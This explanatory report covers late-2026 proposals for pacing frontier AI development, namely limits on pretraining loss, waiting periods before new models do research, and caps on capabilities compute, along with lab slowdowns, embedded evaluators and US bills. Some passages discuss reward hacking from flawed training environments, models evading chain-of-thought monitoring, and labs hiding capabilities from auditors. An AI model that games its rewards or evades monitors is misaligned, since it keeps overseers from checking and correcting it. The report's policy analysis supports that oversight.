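Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that are meant to get preparation started without a trigger. Karnofsky argues that ambitious but achievable goals motivate people better than requirements that nobody expects to meet. Anthropic was early in meeting its goal for finding jailbreaks, which gives his argument some support. But if Anthropic misses a goal, its policy requires it only to discuss the failure in a Risk Report, and it can keep training more capable models.

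## How could measurements set the pace of AI development?

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. In November and December 2026, people at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed ways to do this, each based on something labs can measure. Rules about how labs use their models and chips for research look more promising than a limit on a single score, because labs could keep improving their models in ways the score doesn't measure. But nobody has a tested way to decide when it is safe to speed up again.

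### What a pacing rule has to specify

Pacing means controlling the speed of AI development rather than stopping it, as a pause would. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes development going faster when society is comfortable with its security and resilience, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm its institutions. Leicht complains that nobody knows how this would work in practice, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first.

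A workable rule has to specify what labs measure, what the limit is, what they must do when they reach it, what allows them to continue, and how outsiders can check. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers only some of this. It specifies what to measure (the pace of progress) and the limit (double the baseline), but reaching the limit rarely obliges the company to slow down.

### A limit on pretraining loss

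OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on loss would be a level that labs promise not to go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). In chain-of-thought monitoring, a lab checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Once labs reached the milestone, they could move on to the next limit.

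Loss has a practical advantage over Anthropic's threshold. Pachocki points out that loss measures progress regardless of how much of development AI has automated, so labs would not have to agree on whether people or AI systems caused an improvement.

Loss is also related to the danger that Pachocki wants labs to control. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Improvements in loss would therefore make chain-of-thought monitoring less useful, which is a good reason to limit them until labs have a better way to monitor models.

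Pachocki did not set the first limit. If the recent trend holds, within months OpenAI could reach the range where he expects further transformative abilities, which would leave labs little time to negotiate.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: labs' results are hard to compare, loss has no direct connection to evaluations that labs can act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. They add that he doesn't say who would judge whether a lab has kept to the limit.

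Labs are hard to compare partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 190. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their average losses are 0.76 and 0.63. A rule against going below 0.68 per token would stop only the second model.

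Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves that problem, because both models then score 0.19. Labs would also need to use the same test text, since each currently measures loss on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test set. Mowshowitz would initially accept scores that can't be compared between labs, because each lab's own trend is still informative.

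### What a limit on loss would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that using loss as a limit has serious drawbacks.

His main objection is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports a stronger counterexample from Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the higher-scoring model.

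Ivanov estimates from models with public weights that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the leading private models behave the same way. If Anthropic's pace has doubled since late 2025, halving it would only return the company to its earlier speed. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because labs would move researchers and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

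Kaplan thinks this shift could make AI more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If a task rewards a model for a high score rather than for doing what people wanted, more training on it can teach the model to cheat.

Labs could also game the limit. Kaplan argues that a lab could change its training so that loss looks worse without making the model less capable, using almost no extra resources. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, one such token in the test text makes the model's average loss infinite.

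An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data. The auditor might also have to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the lab had hidden. Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. For example, a lab might train its model to predict several tokens at once for legitimate reasons and get a worse score on ordinary prediction as a result.

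A limit on finished models also lets unused research build up. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Kaplan's concern that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. If a lab's algorithms became three times as efficient and its supply of chips tripled during a year-long limit, the lab could then train a model with nine times the effective compute of its last one. A rival that stole the new algorithms could use them before the limit ended.

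Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates one, and that it does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They still favour a limit on loss, but would prefer it to also restrict research into better pretraining algorithms. They think reinforcement learning on today's base models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

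Kaplan proposes that, alongside loss, labs track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability measure would fill the largest gap in Pachocki's proposal, since a model that improved through reinforcement learning would score higher on it. Labs could also use the evasion measure to check whether their safeguards were keeping up.

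But these measurements would still need limits. The measurement most relevant to automated research is also among the least precise, as the wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows. Labs could more easily use such an imprecise measurement to trigger closer inspection than to decide when everyone must stop.

### A wait before new models do research

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had to slow its improvement of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

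Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei says AI's part in its own development ranges from mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to building a successor without any human involvement or understanding. The wait is meant to draw a line somewhere between these extremes.

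This rule directly limits the speed of the loop in which each model helps build the next. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year to build on one another, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. The lab's existing models could keep doing research during the wait, so the rule would slow the process without stopping it.

The wait would also give safety staff and outside evaluators time to study the finished model before it helped build another. Anthropic's reviews before internal use now rely heavily on older checkpoints, so studying the finished model could be a considerable improvement.

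The effect of a waiting period depends largely on which models count as significantly more capable. A lab could split one large advance into many small ones and argue that no single model required a wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait would close this loophole, because small gains would eventually add up to a significant one. Kaplan thinks his proposed measurements could be used alongside the waiting period.

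The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The delay is longer for the later milestone because more generations of models have to wait before reaching it. Lifland calls the period a good first step but wants it to be longer.

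Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei would also bar labs from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. Lifland considers this less promising than limiting the computing power labs spend on research. One reason, given by a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, is that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A fixed wait avoids this problem by ending on a set date, but that date may come before anyone has made the model safe.

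### Moving chips away from capabilities research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a lab's chips used to make AI more capable. Each lab would log every job it runs, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data, any AI agents the job started, and the agent that started it, if any.

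The lab would then convert the hours on different kinds of chips into a common unit and divide the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work would include experimenting to find better algorithms, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. The lab would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them.

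In Dean and Larsen's example, a lab without pacing uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research. With pacing, it uses 20%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The lab also devotes more computing power to safeguards and safety research. It could keep its chips in use and earn more from customers while its capabilities research slowed.

On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The delay might be about that long because going from 66% to 15% cuts research computing power by a factor of 4.4. If a lab's supply of chips triples every year, that cut leaves it with as much research computing power as it had about 16 months earlier.

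The percentage cap would weaken as the lab added chips. If the lab kept tripling its chips every year, then after 16 months, 15% of them would provide as much computing power for research as 66% did at the start. A lasting slowdown would require either lowering the percentage over time or fixing the total computing power for research. Larsen and Dean expect the extra year gained from the cap to be insufficient by itself and want governments to use it to set up a more durable policy.

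The cap also needs a definition of capabilities work that labs can't easily get around. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) write that under a good definition, cutting the covered work would substantially slow AI progress even if labs relabeled or adjusted their activities, and reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify a job. Counting everything a lab does would meet these requirements, but would leave no computing power for safety research or customers. They therefore prefer a narrower definition that counts doubtful cases as capabilities work.

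| Proposal | What labs measure | Limit | Action at the limit | Condition for moving on | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss and other measurements | Common limits, not yet set | Do not develop models past the limit | A concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Not specified |
| Kaplan | Loss, overall capability, evasion of monitoring, and AI's effect on research speed | Not yet set | Could work with Amodei's wait | Would depend on the agreed limits | Embedded evaluators, among others |
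| Amodei's wait | Whether a new model is significantly more capable | 60 to 90 days at first | Keep the model out of capabilities research | The end of the wait, which an agency could extend | Government agency and embedded evaluators |
| Dean and Larsen | Share of computing power used for capabilities research | 15% in their main estimate | Move chips to customers and safety work | A more durable policy | Independent auditor |

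Dean and Larsen's proposal is the most complete because it specifies what to count and how to check it. It also applies during research, whereas a limit on loss applies only to the resulting models. But both estimates of how much these rules would slow progress come from the AI Futures Project, which strongly favours a slowdown. The estimates also depend on uncertain forecasts of how AI will speed up research.

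### What the labs have slowed so far

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

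Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months. The company limited internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the delay slowed Anthropic. One commenter on the post asked whether the company might have just finished training some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would probably expose a fake pause.

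The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland says the estimate comes from the group's forecasting model and thinks it slightly understates the effect. The postponement is so short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will let the company make up some of the delay, though "far from all" of it.

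A rough calculation, separate from the AI Futures Project's model, shows how a six-week delay can shrink to a few days. Suppose a new model would make research faster by a fraction x. If the model arrives T days late, the lab misses out on that extra speed for T days, and its later milestones move back by:

postponement = T × x / (1 + x)

With T at 42 days, the postponement is two days for a model that would make research 5% faster, about three days for one that would make it 8% faster, and 21 days for one that would double its speed. The formula assumes that dangerous capabilities depend on steady research progress. If they depended on this particular training run, the postponement could be close to the full 42 days.

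Amodei and Lifland may therefore both be right. The next Claude model could arrive several weeks late but benefit from better algorithms that Anthropic finds in the meantime. Even a delay that hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive is useful if Anthropic strengthens its security before there is a new model to steal. Lifland's estimate also covers only the training delay, and moving more than 100 people away from capabilities work may slow research further.

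Anthropic's other measure is an experiment in which it will not use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the training delay if the company keeps doing it. He estimates that it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A short wait for every model can add up to more than one longer delay. The experiment also gives the company practice with a rule it may later have to follow for much longer.

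OpenAI says it has slowed down too. The Rupture Brief reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, wrote on 30 November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They named no outside body that had verified the pause.

Neither company has announced a measurement that would automatically trigger another slowdown. Anthropic's delay ends when the company is satisfied with its own safety work, so the delay is more a test of the company's willingness to slow down than of any of the proposed rules.

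### Checking from inside the labs

Pacing rules concern things that outsiders can't see, such as which models help with research. In September, Anthropic announced that its planned embedded evaluators would have access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so they could verify safety practices and report incidents.

Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says six METR staff now have employee-like access and compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

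In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it explains that each works within an agreed scope. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators with this kind of access could check a waiting period fairly easily. They could look through access records to see whether anyone had used a new model for capabilities research, and talk to the people doing the work. To verify a limit on loss, they would have to inspect training code and data, and to verify a cap on research computing power, they would need records of almost everything the lab's chips did.

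Redactions make it harder for the public to use what evaluators find, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. A rule with a clear limit would reduce this problem, because an evaluator could report whether the lab had complied without revealing how its algorithms work. For example, reporting that "no capabilities team used the model for 60 days" would help rivals very little.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method of logging and auditing could not withstand strong pressure to cheat. A lab might rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of its accounts, or classify capabilities research as something else. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when a company was trying to mislead its auditors.

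They also want labs to publish descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects from the work that doesn't count as capabilities research. Projects that used more computing power would be more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the computing power for this work went to hidden capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). At 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Large-scale cheating would therefore be risky, although an auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

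The penalty for misreporting matters as much as the chance of discovery. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks that California law requires. Later, they could report them in financial disclosures, where false statements carry greater legal risk, so executives would have a strong reason to check the figures.

### The bills before Congress

Labs can withdraw from voluntary agreements, so Amodei wants the US government to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to have the power to block public releases, internal deployments and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power. He expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is still weak, but he thinks the government should make those decisions rather than trust companies to weigh the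 risks of their own work.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act includes no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. On its own, approval at release would do little about automated research, because it would not cover a company's internal use of the model.

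The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, deals most directly with pace. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progress is twice as fast as it used to be, labs would make as much progress in that time as they used to make in three years. The draft has one Republican backer. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

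Amodei thinks federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply with AI regulations should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

### Who would benefit, and who might not comply

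Opponents suspect that established labs want rules that protect them from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Large companies can afford auditors, secure data centres and legal staff more easily than small ones. A limit on capabilities could also keep the leading companies ahead.

Some proposals carry more risk of regulatory capture than others. A wait before using much stronger models for research would mainly slow the companies that have such models, and might help smaller rivals catch up. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would also spare newcomers the cost of compliance. The risk is greater if labs write the limits themselves and score their own models on private data, as they could under Pachocki's proposal. Outside evaluators and a public test set would reduce that risk.

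Foreign competition is harder to deal with. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports export controls on chips to protect that lead. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which aim to restrain China.

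Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If US labs halved their pace while Chinese labs kept going at the old US pace, the lead would last 12 to 24 months. If US labs stopped completely, it would last 6 to 12 months. These figures are probably too low, since Chinese developers learn partly from US models and would also slow down if those models improved more slowly.

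Lifland doubts that this would be enough time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei also favours coordination with China, but Lifland thinks he relies too heavily on a domestic slowdown. They disagree largely about how close researchers are to making superintelligent AI safe. A one-year lead could be enough if the remaining work takes months rather than a decade.

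An international agreement would need a way to detect secret projects. Many plans rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, assuming that nobody can train a dangerous model without one. Kaplan cast doubt on that assumption when he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power.

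By a rough calculation, such a project could use fewer than 10,000 chips. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 25,000 of them would complete 10²⁶ operations in just under four months. With training methods three times as efficient, about 8,300 chips could produce the same model in the same time.

A commenter replying to backslashN points out that Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, which may have used several times as much computing power. The lab that built the Claude models had also run a huge number of experiments to find efficient methods, which a secret project would need to discover or steal. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

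The disclosure is therefore a greater problem for detecting hidden projects than for pacing known companies. Dean and Larsen's method counts all of a company's computing power, so a small training run would still appear in the company's records. An agreement that relied on finding large clusters would have to monitor smaller ones as training became more efficient. It would also have to keep the most efficient methods secret. Plan A, one of the international plans the AI Futures Project recommends, would instead make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them.
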